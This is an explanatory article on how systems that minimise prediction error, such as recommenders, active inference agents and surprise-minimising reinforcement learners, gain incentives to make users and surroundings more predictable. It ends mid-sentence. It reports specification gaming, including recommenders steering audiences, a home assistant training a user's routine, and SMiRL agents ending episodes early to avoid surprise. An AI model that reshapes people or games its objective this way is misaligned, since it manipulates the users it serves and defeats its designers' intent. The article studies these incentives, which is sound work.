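# How agents that minimise prediction error can make people and their surroundings more predictable

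## Prediction error and the two ways to reduce it

Prediction error is the gap between what a system predicted and what then happened. Many machine-learning systems learn by reducing it. A language model adjusts its internal numbers to give more probability to the words that come next in a text. A video site's recommender learns to predict clicks in much the same way, and some robots and game-playing programs learn to prefer actions whose results they can predict. In each case, a formula turns the prediction and the outcome into a single number, which engineers call a loss if lower is better and a score if higher is better. Training lowers the loss or raises the score.

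A system's prediction error can fall because the system predicts better or because the thing it predicts has become easier to predict, a change the system may have helped cause. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a recommender whose owners judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. Its accuracy rises if the model improves, but also if the audience changes so that its clicks are easier to predict. The paper calls the second effect auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own outputs. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of predictions that influence the outcomes they are about, calls the first route learning and the second steering.

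### How to score a forecast

Suppose a person picks film A or film B every evening, and a system predicts the probability of each choice beforehand. One way to score the system is by its surprise, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the chosen film. The surprise is 0.693 nats if that probability was 50%, 0.051 if it was 95%, and 2.996 if it was 5%. The average surprise over many evenings is called the log loss, or cross-entropy. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that large language models are trained to minimise this quantity.

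Some plausible scoring formulas reward exaggeration. One is the absolute gap between the stated probability of A and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the person picks A and 0 otherwise. If the true chance of A is 60%, a system that states 60% has an expected gap of 0.48, while a system that states 100% does better, with an expected gap of 0.40. Squaring the gap fixes this, because the expected score is then 0.24 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%. The squared version is called the Brier score, after a 1950 paper. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with being the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

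A scoring rule is proper if honest probabilities earn the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other forecast earns as much. The log and Brier rules are both strictly proper. But honest probabilities are guaranteed the best expected score only if the forecast does not affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when it does, the best-scoring forecast is usually not honest.

### Why predictable outcomes pay

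If the person picks A exactly half the time, with no pattern, a perfect predictor gives A a probability of 50% every evening. Its average error is 0.693 nats per choice, however long it trains. This remaining error is the entropy of the person's choices, which is the average surprise of a predictor that knows the true probabilities. A predictor with the wrong probabilities has a higher average error, and Waghmare and Ziegel call the excess the divergence. For example, a predictor that gives A a probability of 70% has an average error of 0.780 nats, and training can remove only the 0.087 nats of divergence.

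Now let the same person come to pick A 95% of the time. The perfect predictor's loss drops to 0.199. No better model could have gained that 0.494 while the person stayed as they were. The average log loss of three fixed forecasts, before and after the change, looks like this:

| Stated probability of A | Person picks A 50% of the time | Person picks A 95% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
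| 70% | 0.780 | 0.399 |
| 95% | 1.524 | 0.199 |

A mediocre forecast of 70% has a lower loss for the changed person (0.399) than a perfect forecast has for the original one (0.693). Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a deployed model's loss into its loss under present conditions and the change in loss from the shift the model itself causes (the steering term). In the bottom row, a system states 95% about someone who is really at 50%, so it starts with a loss of 1.524, more than double that of an even guess. If its recommendations then bring the person to 95%, the steering term is −1.325 and the total loss is 0.199. The model therefore scores very badly on data from before deployment but very well on data from after it.

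All of this applies beyond films and the log rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) proves that under a proper rule, the expected score of a forecaster who reports the true distribution is a convex function of that distribution. (For the log rule, the function is minus the entropy.) This means the score for a blend of two distributions never exceeds the average of the scores for the two separately. Suppose two people share an account and a coin toss decides who uses it each evening. One picks A 95% of the time and the other picks B 95% of the time. A predictor given the viewer's identity has an expected log loss (minus the score) of 0.199. Without that information, the chance of A is even and the expected loss is 0.693. The function must be convex because extra information never lowers an honest forecaster's expected score under a proper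 rule.

A strictly convex curve has no peak in its interior, so for any uncertain state of affairs, some more extreme one allows a higher score. Under the log and Brier rules, an even split allows the lowest score, and every step from there toward either end raises it. In the film example, the Brier loss of a perfect predictor falls from 0.25 to 0.0475. An asymmetric rule may allow a higher score at one end than at the other, but under any strictly proper rule, at least one end allows a higher score than any uncertain state does. When the system forecasts a quantity such as a price and is scored by squared error, variance takes the place of entropy. Even a perfect forecast of the average has an expected loss equal to the variance, so a steadier price reduces the loss.

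Entropy also gives a rough measure of how much choice is left. *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) converts the entropy of a user's next choice into an effective number of equally likely options by raising *e* to the power of the entropy. The person who picks A half the time has two effective options, which falls to 1.22 if they pick A 95% of the time.

None of these figures is a fixed floor, because entropy depends on what the predictor knows. The limit is 0.693 only for a system that knows nothing about the particular evening. For film ratings, a system can improve its predictions a fair amount by getting better information, without changing the person. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) took 551 forecasts that members of the film-rating site MovieLens had made of their own ratings for films they had not seen, and compared them with the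 ratings they later gave. The members' forecasts had a correlation of 0.69 with the later ratings, against 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders that the researchers trained. Adding the member's forecast to all the machine information cut the mean squared error by 26%. So part of what looks like randomness in a person is information that the system lacks, and a system can get some of it by asking. But members left 98.8% of the prompts unanswered, and a system can also lower the entropy by making the person simpler, which doesn't require any answers.

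### How a system's output reaches the outcome

When a recommender predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently. Prominent videos get more clicks, so the prediction helps to make itself true, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note. Recommendations can affect more than clicks. Chen and colleagues describe a field experiment on MovieLens in which recommendations changed what members expected of films they hadn't seen and, through those expectations, what they watched.

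Forecasts can also shift the judgements of people who read them. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) studied how people rate items when a recommender shows them its predicted rating. Users tended to rate toward the displayed number whether or not it was accurate. They could also detect systems that manipulated the predictions, which suggests some limit on crude manipulation. Such evidence from real people is scarce in this field, but the study did not address whether any system learned to take advantage of users' responses. Forecasts can also influence people in ways that increase prediction error, as when a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road and drivers switch to that road and fill it.

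A system can also reduce its prediction error by changing which people it has to predict, without changing anyone's mind. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a media outlet whose inflammatory articles attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones. Losing the moderate readers may show up as an improvement in a recommender's accuracy figures. In the film example, suppose that half the customers pick A 50% of the time and the other half pick it 95% of the time. A predictor that can tell the two groups apart and knows how often each picks A has an average log loss of 0.446. If the customers who pick A 50% of the time cancel their subscriptions, the average falls to 0.199.

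A robot or software agent that controls part of its surroundings and predicts its own sensor readings can block, switch off or move away from whatever makes the readings vary, without relying on a person to act for it.

### Why shaping the outcome counts as specification gaming

In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over instead of stacking it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020) uses this case to illustrate its title term, which means any behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving what the designer intended.

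Making people or surroundings more predictable fits that description whenever the designer wanted good predictions of the world as it would otherwise be. The owner of a film service, for example, presumably wants to find out what customers like. But the loss is calculated only from the forecast and the actual outcome, not from what would have happened if the system had behaved differently. The logs are identical whether a customer always loved film A or came to love it because of the recommender. Krueger and colleagues call the shift in a news audience a form of cheating because the designer cares how the system reaches high accuracy but has specified only the accuracy, and it is hard to write a metric that rewards accuracy only when it comes from better predictions.

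One might hope to repair the metric by adjusting for difficulty. Meteorologists have an adjustment of this kind, because some places and seasons have more predictable weather than others, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that a raw score confounds that intrinsic predictability with the forecaster's performance. A skill score compares the forecaster with a reference, typically the local historical record, so that 0 means no better than the reference and 1 means perfect. Applied to the customer who moved from 50% to 95%, the adjustment depends entirely on which record serves as the reference. Against the old record the system earns a skill of 0.71, as if the steering had been insight. Against the new record it earns 0. (Skill scores are also generally improper, so they bring back the incentive to misreport.)

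The underlying mistake is to assume that an agent cannot affect its own task specification, which Krakovna and colleagues observe is common among designers. The assumption is safe in a sealed simulation but false in the real world, where part of the specification may be in people's minds. Their hypothetical traffic system could earn high reward either by giving users good directions or by nudging them toward destinations that are easier to reach. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, distinguishes systems that game a training signal from systems that break the intended constraints of their environment. Shaping has elements of both. The loss suits a world that does not respond to the agent, but the designer has not prevented such responses.

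Not everyone would call this gaming. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the technical literature by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), treats the model with the lowest loss after deployment as typically the more desirable one to find, even when steering contributes to that low loss. That is reasonable if the loss captures everything the deployer cares about. Oesterheld and colleagues note that in recommendation the same optimum can be manipulative. The mathematics is the same in both cases, and only the designer's purpose determines whether the result counts as desirable or manipulative.

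### The collision alarm

Influencing the outcome it predicts cannot in itself be a predictor's fault, because some predictors are built to do so. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that alerts drivers to imminent collisions. If it forecasts a crash and the driver brakes in time to prevent one, the alarm has done its job even though its forecast was wrong. Suppose the alarm put the chance of a crash at 90%. Its surprise is 2.303 if the driver avoids the crash, but only 0.105 if the warning comes too late and the car crashes. Training that rewarded low error on such records would therefore give the alarm an incentive to warn late.

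Kehrenberg and colleagues describe US school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then spend resources on those students, hoping to make the forecasts fail. In medicine, acting on a prediction can instead help make it come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves palliative radiotherapy for the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so they lose the treatment, although their tumours respond to it best. They die sooner, and the model still ranks patients correctly by survival. The paper proves for a simplified setting that a model can harm patients and keep its accuracy, and its simulations produce such cases without extreme treatment effects. In the same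 setting, a fall in accuracy sometimes means that using the model helped patients.

Whether a system's influence is wanted therefore depends on whether the change serves the system's purpose, and a change in prediction error is poor evidence either way. Krueger and colleagues describe this in terms of alignment. The alarm alters its data in a way that agrees with the goal of fewer collisions, while a recommender that reshapes its audience works against the goal of predicting its existing users' interests. The test is easy to apply when someone can state the goal without mentioning prediction, as with crashes, graduations or survival. It is much harder to apply to a recommender, which may be changing the interests it should serve. Freezing those interests would also be wrong, because people also change their tastes in response to good arguments and new evidence. Krueger and colleagues distinguish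 a system with no incentive to alter preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them, and often prefer the former.

### When the incentive takes hold

A system that minimises prediction error will learn or plan to shape what it predicts under three conditions. It must be able to affect the outcome, that effect must change its score, and its training or planning must be able to exploit the link between its actions and its score.

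A rain forecaster cannot reduce its error by making the weather more predictable, because its forecasts do not affect the rain. A model trained once on a fixed archive may influence its readers after release, but this does not affect its loss unless it is later trained on data from after the release. The least obvious condition is that the learner must optimise for more than its immediate score. A myopic learner, which should optimise only that score, may drive away unpredictable customers by accident, but its training does not reward it for the more predictable audience that results later, so it has no incentive to learn to do this.

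Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is hidden from a learner that would not pick the behaviour up more often than chance even with ample capacity and training, revealed if the learner would pick it up, and pursued if the learner actually does. Small changes of method can reveal a hidden incentive, as happened in their simulations when they added an outer layer of training that copies the more successful learners. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a 2026 proposal for a safe predictor, describes the same pressure when engineers follow the common practice of choosing among saved versions of a model by their error after deployment. By that reasoning, a myopic training algorithm offers little protection if its developers keep whichever version has the best live accuracy, because the selection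 rewards steering even though no single training step does.

Good behaviour alone does not show which situation a system is in. A learner may fail to pursue an incentive that its training revealed because it has too little capacity or data, because another way of improving its score is easier, or by luck. Krueger and colleagues therefore built test environments simple enough for them to be confident that a learner would pursue any revealed incentive.

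## The dark room problem in theories of surprise minimisation

When a recommender makes its audience more predictable, this is a side effect of its training. In one theory of the brain, by contrast, the purpose of action is to make the world match a prediction. This theory, the free energy principle, was developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and holds that living things persist by avoiding surprising sensations. Surprise is the same logarithmic measure used for the film forecasts, but calculated from the organism's own model of the world. Friston and others have drawn from the principle an account of perception and action called active inference, which engineers also use to design robots and software.

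*Collective behavior from surprise minimization* (2023), which models animals moving in groups, describes two ways an agent can minimise surprise. It can change its beliefs so that an observation is no longer surprising, or it can act to avoid surprising observations. Someone who expects to be warm and feels cold can conclude that the heating is off, or turn it on.

An agent can rarely calculate surprise exactly, because it would have to add up the probability of the observation under every possible hidden cause. Instead, it minimises free energy, which is easier to calculate. *Scaling active inference* (2019) explains that free energy is an upper bound on surprise. Free energy equals surprise plus the divergence between the agent's beliefs about the hidden causes and the beliefs it ought to have after the observation.

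Suppose an agent indoors thinks there is a 50% chance of rain, and its model gives drumming on the roof a probability of 80% in rain and 10% in dry weather. If it hears drumming, which the model gave an overall probability of 45%, the surprise is 0.80 nats. The agent's free energy is 1.26 nats if it keeps its belief in rain at 50%. Updating to the correct 89% lowers its free energy to 0.80, the minimum it can reach through perception alone. But silence has a surprise of only 0.60, so the agent can lower its free energy further by going somewhere quiet.

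### The objection

A dark, silent room that never changes allows perfect prediction. The dark room problem is that agents that only minimise surprise should find such a room and stay in it, yet people and most other animals do not. The room lowers prediction error without improving the predictor, just as a steered film audience does. Whatever keeps organisms out of such rooms might also keep an artificial agent from simplifying its surroundings.

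*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the dark room objection as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Christopher Thornton) and a philosopher (Andy Clark). Thornton argues that the theory faces a dilemma, because surprise depends on the model that supplies the probabilities. If the model can be anything, the theory fits any behaviour and is true by definition. If the agent has no model beyond the frequencies of its raw sensations, the theory has real content but wrongly predicts that animals will shut out sensation or retreat into the dark.

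Friston replies that the dark room minimises the wrong quantity. The entropy of sensations, H(s), is zero in a dark room, but the theory concerns H(s|m), the average surprise of sensations under the agent's model m. An animal's body and brain count as part of its model. If the model gives darkness a probability of 1%, every dark moment has a surprise of 4.6 nats, even if the darkness never changes. A creature that evolved in a rich environment will therefore leave, while one that evolved in caves will stay.

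Thornton answers with four imaginary robots that film football matches. Each minimises surprise under a different model, and each has a blob of pink pixels in the corner of its image. One crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edges. Another does nothing, because blobs are unsurprising under its model. A third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room, because tartan is the texture its model makes most likely. The fourth identifies a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Clark points out that selection would weed out robots that behaved uselessly, which limits the choice of model. An artificial agent's designer, however, has to do the selecting and may do it badly.

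Friston, Thornton and Clark agree that the idea of surprise reduction is right in an important respect. Friston grants that a bare principle of minimum surprise is a tautology, since agents that frequent unsurprising states are in those states frequently. He maintains, however, that the free energy principle explains how organisms minimise surprise. Clark grants that the dark room does not attract creatures like us, but doubts that the principle explains every important feature of the human mind. Thornton still objects that the principle needs other processes to set the probabilities and cannot explain those processes itself.

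Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, studied the problem with a simulated agent and attributed it mainly to the long-standing belief that agents should have accurate models of the world. An agent with an accurate model of a dark room predicts darkness and has no error to correct. If its model wrongly predicts light, the agent can remove the error by finding light.

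### The exchange of 2020

The psychologists Sun and Firestone reopened the argument in 2020 with *The Dark Room Problem*. They reject the answer that hunger would drive the agent out, because hunger in a dark room is predictable. It grows until the agent dies, and an agent that only minimises prediction error has no other reason to eat. They also doubt that exploration solves the problem. Leaving the room might improve an agent's predictions in the long run, but people also ride rollercoasters and read poetry, which don't clearly make them better at predicting.

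They concede that, on Friston's reply, the agent would leave the room, because it predicts that it will not linger there and can reduce its error by leaving. But they object that the same reasoning could explain anything. They compare it to the behaviourist B.F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky dismissed as either false or trivially true. Thirst is also hard to explain, because an agent that predicts it will drink, and has not drunk, could remove the error by dropping the prediction. Making the prediction unrevisable doesn't solve this, because people on hunger strike or a religious fast do revise it.

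Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that useful predictions have to be optimistic. A starving animal's model continues to predict adequate blood sugar, and the mismatch with its actual blood sugar makes the animal forage. Whether an agent acts or revises its prediction depends on precision, the confidence attached to each prediction. Some bodily predictions have high precision from birth, while others gain it through habit or from parents and peers. In a hunger striker, a social or ideological expectation temporarily has higher precision than the bodily one. The three therefore accept that accurate prediction is not enough, because the agent needs more confidence than the evidence at first warrants.

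Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue instead, in *Curious Inferences*, that an agent that minimises error over a long period has to reduce its uncertainty about the world now, even if its error rises for a while. They argue that this does more than redefine surprise, because the mathematics yields testable predictions about, for example, eye movements. They concede that the approach may never explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail, and that the free energy principle is a framework that nobody can test on its own.

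### Risk, ambiguity and information

Optimistic predictions and curiosity both appear in expected free energy, the quantity by which an active inference agent compares plans. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, write it as risk plus ambiguity. In a version based on what the agent will observe, the formula is:

G = Σ Q(o) ln [Q(o) / P(o)] + average H[P(o | s)]

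The first term is risk, the divergence of the predicted outcomes Q(o) from the preferred outcomes P(o). Preferences are probabilities, so an agent that prefers food with probability 0.9 has a model in which it finds food nine times out of ten. The second term is ambiguity, the average entropy of the observations given the true state s of the world. Ambiguity is high when the same state could produce many different observations, so observing reveals little about the state.

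Here are four places that this agent could go:

| Place | Entropy of observations | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dark room, never any food | 0 | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |
| Kitchen, food 80% of the time, in plain view | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Same kitchen, through a faulty camera that shows food 80% of the time at random | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Sealed room, always food | 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |

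In the dark room, the agent is certain of an outcome to which its preferences give a probability of only 0.1, so the risk is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30. The risk for the kitchen is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.04. An agent that minimised only the entropy of its observations would pick either of the two rooms with zero entropy, regardless of which had food. The active inference agent picks the kitchen with the clear view.

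The same total is also the expected surprise relative to the preferences minus the expected information gain. Information gain is how much the agent expects an observation to change its beliefs. In the kitchen, the expected surprise is 0.54 and the information gain is 0.50, because looking settles whether there is food, so the total is 0.04. The faulty camera has the same expected surprise but no information gain, so its total is 0.54. Unpredictable observations therefore add little to the total if the agent can learn from them, while pure noise counts in full. This is why such an agent would turn on the light in a dark room, although it can't predict what it will see. The ambiguity term also biases the agent towards situations where its observations are clear, which Da Costa and colleagues compare to looking for lost keys under a streetlight.

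Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, answered both replies with a room similar to the last one in the table. Their "Homeostatic Room" has an intravenous drip, a thermostat and anything else the body needs. They think a surprise minimiser should want to stay there, yet people would probably leave. In the food example, the agent leaves the sealed room for the kitchen because the information is worth more than the certain meal. But if its preference for food is 0.99 instead of 0.9, the sealed room has an expected free energy of 0.01 and the kitchen 0.43, so it stays. Curiosity therefore makes the agent leave only if its preference for food is weak enough, and the principle of minimising surprise doesn't determine how strong that preference is.

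This supports Sun and Firestone's main charge, that optimism brings desires back into a theory that was supposed to do without them. Which predictions count as optimistic depends on what the agent wants. An ascetic's optimistic prediction is a day of solitary meditation, and someone else's is a feast with friends. Pessimistic predictions are also a problem. A person who expects to drink too much tonight may ask friends to keep watch, but an agent that fulfils its own predictions should drink more. They also ask whether the long run means a day, a lifetime or the history of the species. They grant that leaving a dark room can reduce error in the long run, and that similar objections apply to explanations that appeal to beliefs and desires. Klein (2020) sides with them in an unpublished note, *Predictive Processing*. He finds no desires, drives or reward signals in the theory, and adds that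 correcting errors step by step may be too slow when a lion is approaching.

*The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark room problem as a set of concerns about whether the theory has empirical content, whether it can specify where an organism will go instead, and whether it can account for exploration. The first concern still applies to the theory as psychology, since critics can fairly ask where the preferences come from. It matters less to an engineer, who can write the preferences down. The preferences that Sun and Firestone regard as desires smuggled into the theory are then an explicit part of the design, and they do keep the agent out of the dark room.

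### When the preferred outcomes involve people

Preferences stop an agent from simplifying its surroundings only when the simpler surroundings conflict with those preferences. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024), a theoretical paper without experiments, illustrates this with several imagined products. A driver-assistance system with no preferred destination might minimise surprise by keeping the car in the garage, and adding a destination solves the problem. A harder case is a music loudspeaker that senses its user through a motion sensor and a hand-proximity sensor. The user's movements are hard to predict, so the loudspeaker has an incentive to keep interactions short and simple and to "entrain the user to move predictably". If the user walks away, it may learn to turn the sound down to avoid an unexpected touch.

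The paper presents this as an advantage, and a loudspeaker that rarely needs adjusting is convenient. But the same reasoning applies to behaviour that matters more. Suppose a home assistant's preferences give a probability of 0.9 to its user following a set evening routine, and the user follows it 60% of the time. The risk is 0.31. If the assistant can get the user to follow it 90% of the time, the risk falls to zero, so a plan that changes the user scores better than one that leaves them alone, unless another preference counts against it. Unlike log loss, a fixed preference limits how predictable it is worth making the user, since the risk rises again to 0.11 at 100%. But the designer sets that limit, and the user may have had good reasons to skip the routine on the other 40% of evenings.

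The information-seeking term does not remove this incentive. It rewards the assistant for learning about the user, which may include learning how to influence them. An agent can also intervene on people directly to get information that improves its predictions, even if the intervention is as harmless as in the next two examples. When the loudspeaker's motion sensor detects nothing, the speaker can vary the sound to provoke a response and find out whether anyone is there. A companion robot in the same paper might squirm to see how its owner reacts.

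Murray-Smith and colleagues recognise that a computer's preferences can conflict with its user's, and they want the computer's to serve the user's. In their example, a car's preferences match its estimate of the driver's. When the driver's movements become hard to predict, the car can reduce future surprise by passing the controls through more directly, giving the driver more control. Minimising surprise can therefore lead a machine either to defer to a person or to train them, depending on the preferences and the available actions. They also argue that active inference encourages exploration and does not force anyone into a narrow routine, and they propose measuring a user's freedom by how many preferred states the user can reach and in how many ways. But they expect two active inference agents to settle into a "mutually predictable region", where neither has to model unusual behaviour.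 For a person, that region could allow a narrower range of behaviour than they had before.

An agent can make a user more predictable even if its model of the user is wrong. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on assessing agency in AI systems, argues that an agent needs some model of the world, and that having one matters more than whether it is correct. Optimistic predictions work because an agent can act to make a false model true. If the model describes the user's habits, the agent may make it true by changing those habits.

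### Claims about safety

Da Costa and colleagues call active inference "a recipe for safe algorithmic decision-making". They reason that a user can encode the agent's goals explicitly in its world model, that any difference in behaviour then traces back to a difference in the model, and that minimising risk makes the agent avoid outcomes it disfavours. This is an advantage over a system whose goals nobody wrote down, but an explicit preference can still have consequences that its author missed. For example, a preference for quiet sensors seems harmless, but it could lead the agent to discourage a person from touching them.

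The preferences don't have to stay fixed either. *Active inference* (2019), which compares the method with reinforcement learning, notes that agents can learn their own preferences over outcomes. If an agent learned them from a user it had already influenced, the learned preferences would reflect that influence.

*Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes a gatekeeper, separate from the agent, that holds the preferences of the people with a stake in the system. The gatekeeper intervenes when the agent's planned behaviour looks too risky, and it hides the preferences from the agent, which is meant to make them harder to game. Gatekeepers were tested on cars in a simulated highway, with 1,200 runs of each configuration. Every five steps, a gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures up to ten steps ahead and judged them by speed, collisions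 and defensive driving. Traffic became safer even when only a few cars had gatekeepers. However, the background cars followed fixed policies, so the experiment could not show how drivers would adapt to the gatekeepers, or whether the gatekeepers would come to shape the drivers' behaviour.

Walters and colleagues also describe a second version of the risk measure, which reverses the sign of the information term so that low-entropy futures score better. They suggest it for safety-critical uses, where exploration is dangerous. In the food example, this raises the kitchen's score from 0.04 to 1.05, while the sealed room stays at 0.11 and the dark room at 2.30. The agent now chooses the sealed room, which has the lowest score, and only its preference for food keeps it out of the dark room. This version may suit a car on a motorway, but a gatekeeper that applied it to a service for people would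 favour plans that made users more predictable wherever the stated preferences did not count against this.

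## Game-playing, robot and energy-pricing agents rewarded for avoiding surprise

An active inference agent stays out of the dark room only if its designer has given it suitable preferences. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, left the preferences out. They rewarded simulated agents solely for being in familiar situations, and the agents learned to play Tetris, dodge fireballs and keep their balance. The name stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning. (Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward over time.)

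The free energy principle inspired the reward for avoiding surprise, but the argument for using this reward is that an agent's surroundings are unpredictable. Weather, accidents and other creatures produce novelty whether or not the agent looks for it, so the agent has to work to keep its conditions steady, as people do by building houses.

### The algorithm

SMiRL keeps a running estimate of how probable each state is, called a density. The density starts afresh in each episode, which is one game or one attempt at a task. These steps then repeat until the episode ends:

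1. The agent acts, and a new state follows.
2. The program calculates the probability that the current density gives to the new state. The reward is the logarithm of that probability, r = ln p(s), which is minus the surprise.
3. The program refits the density to all the states so far, including the new one.
4. The agent chooses its next action after seeing the state, the density's parameters and the number of steps so far.

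Between batches of episodes, a standard learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions.

The Tetris board was 4 cells wide and 10 high, and the agent's density model recorded the share of the time that each of the 40 cells had been full. If a cell has been full 10% of the time, it contributes −0.11 to the reward when it is empty and −2.30 when it is full. A cell that has been full half the time contributes −0.69 whether it is full or empty. The agent therefore earns the most reward if the board looks much the same throughout the game.

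The agent needs to see the density's parameters because the reward for a state depends on what came before it. Suppose a robot spends ten steps outdoors in changeable weather and then enters a shelter. After ten steps inside, the density gives the shelter a probability of 50%, so another step there has a surprise of 0.69 nats. After 90 steps inside, the surprise falls to 0.11 nats. An agent that sees the parameters can learn to put up with an unfamiliar place because staying there will make it familiar.

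When a recommender's error falls, it can be hard to tell whether the model improved or the audience changed. SMiRL separates these two effects, because refitting the density improves the predictions while the policy learns to make the states easier to predict. The densities are also crude, and the one for Tetris cannot represent how one move leads to the next, so most of the improvement has to come from the agent's actions.

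### What the agents learned

After 3,000 epochs of training, the Tetris agent played almost perfectly and never lost. It did as well as an agent trained on the game's own penalty for losing. Two novelty-seeking algorithms built more and more varied patterns of blocks, and their scores got worse. In two scenarios from the video game Doom, SMiRL agents learned to dodge fireballs. All these results are averages over six runs with different random seeds. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) also found that a surprise minimiser solved Tetris, using five seeds. Their paper shares an author with the first.

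Berseth and colleagues also trained a simulated humanoid robot on three tasks, with 12 seeds per task. In the first, the robot started out sliding towards a cliff. In the second, a treadmill carried it backwards, and in the third, it stood on a pedestal while boxes flew at it. The robot learned to brace itself at the cliff edge, jump forward on the treadmill and stay on the pedestal, and it fell in fewer episodes of all three tasks. Novelty-seeking robots learned to jump off the cliff and the pedestal.

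These successes came only after the researchers closed a loophole. Survival was not part of the agents' objective, and ending an episode early was an easier way to avoid surprise. In the Doom scenarios, agents at first learned to end each episode as soon as possible, because the next one would begin in a similar state, so the researchers had to make the player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, an agent could keep its surprise low by quickly stacking pieces in a single tower until it lost. The researchers therefore made a lost game clear the board without ending the episode, so that the density kept its record of the tall tower. After this change, the agent had to learn to clear rows.

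### Surprise now for less surprise later

The HauntedHouse task tested whether an agent would accept more surprise at first in order to have less later. The agent starts on the left of a map with enemies chasing it. To reach a safe room on the right, it has to find doors whose positions change in every episode. The trained agent searches for the doors, which raises its surprise early in the episode, and then has much lower surprise in the safe room.

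SMiRL alone explored too little to discover the safe room, so the researchers added a bonus for visiting new locations. Once the agent had found the room, the reward for avoiding surprise was enough to make the early disruption worthwhile. A temporary rise in prediction error is therefore weak evidence that a system has no incentive to simplify its surroundings, since a system with that incentive may accept more error at first in exchange for less later.

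The researchers can also add states to the density before the episode starts. In one Tetris experiment, they added a picture of a board, either a box or a checkerboard pattern. The agent then arranged the falling pieces to resemble the picture, because a matching board was the least surprising. The density was a false prediction at the start, and the agent's actions made it roughly true. Whoever supplies the initial expectations can thus set the agent's goal without writing a separate reward for it. In another experiment, the researchers added eight recordings of walking to the density and combined the surprise reward with a reward for walking. The robot learned faster and fell less often.

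### Stable and unstable environments

Berseth and colleagues call an environment unstable if its states become varied even when the agent does nothing purposeful. In Tetris, for example, pieces pile up unless someone places them well. To measure instability, they compared the entropy of the states reached by a SMiRL agent, a novelty-seeking agent and an agent that acted at random. They subtracted the random agent's entropy from each of the other two and added the results. A negative total indicates an unstable environment.

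| Game | Novelty seeker minus random | SMiRL minus random | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doom (DefendTheLine) | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Space Invaders | 1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

In Berzerk, random play already has nearly as little entropy as SMiRL can achieve, so the surprise reward gives the agent little incentive to learn. Most of the Atari games the researchers examined lacked a clearly negative total, and they expected SMiRL to do poorly on them. The total is only a rough guide, because Gravitar counts as stable by this measure even though SMiRL lowered its entropy by 26.5.

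Hugessen and colleagues built two small worlds that show more plainly how a surprise minimiser's behaviour depends on its surroundings. In a static maze, the agent stood still instead of looking for the exit, much like an agent in a dark room. In a field of randomly moving butterflies, it caught them because doing so removed movement it could not predict.

People also vary their behaviour whatever a machine does, so they are an unstable environment for an agent that minimises surprise. An agent that would do nothing in a maze therefore has surprise to reduce when it observes human habits.

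### Setting energy prices for office workers

In *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021) rewarded a controller for avoiding surprise while setting energy prices for simulated workers in an office building. Each day, the controller receives the utility's prices and sets its own for the workers, who reduce their costs by changing when they use energy. The controller's ordinary reward depends on the logarithm of the building's energy bill, and the researchers added the SMiRL reward multiplied by a weight, α.

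They hoped the controller would learn faster, since people's energy use is fairly predictable in aggregate. They also thought stability would benefit the workers. In their view, minimising the controller's surprise amounts to minimising how much people's consumption changes from day to day, and people find a stable system easier to live with than one that keeps changing.

The controller's density is a separate normal distribution for each hour of the day. If *s* is today's consumption in an hour, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of past consumption in that hour, the surprise reward is:

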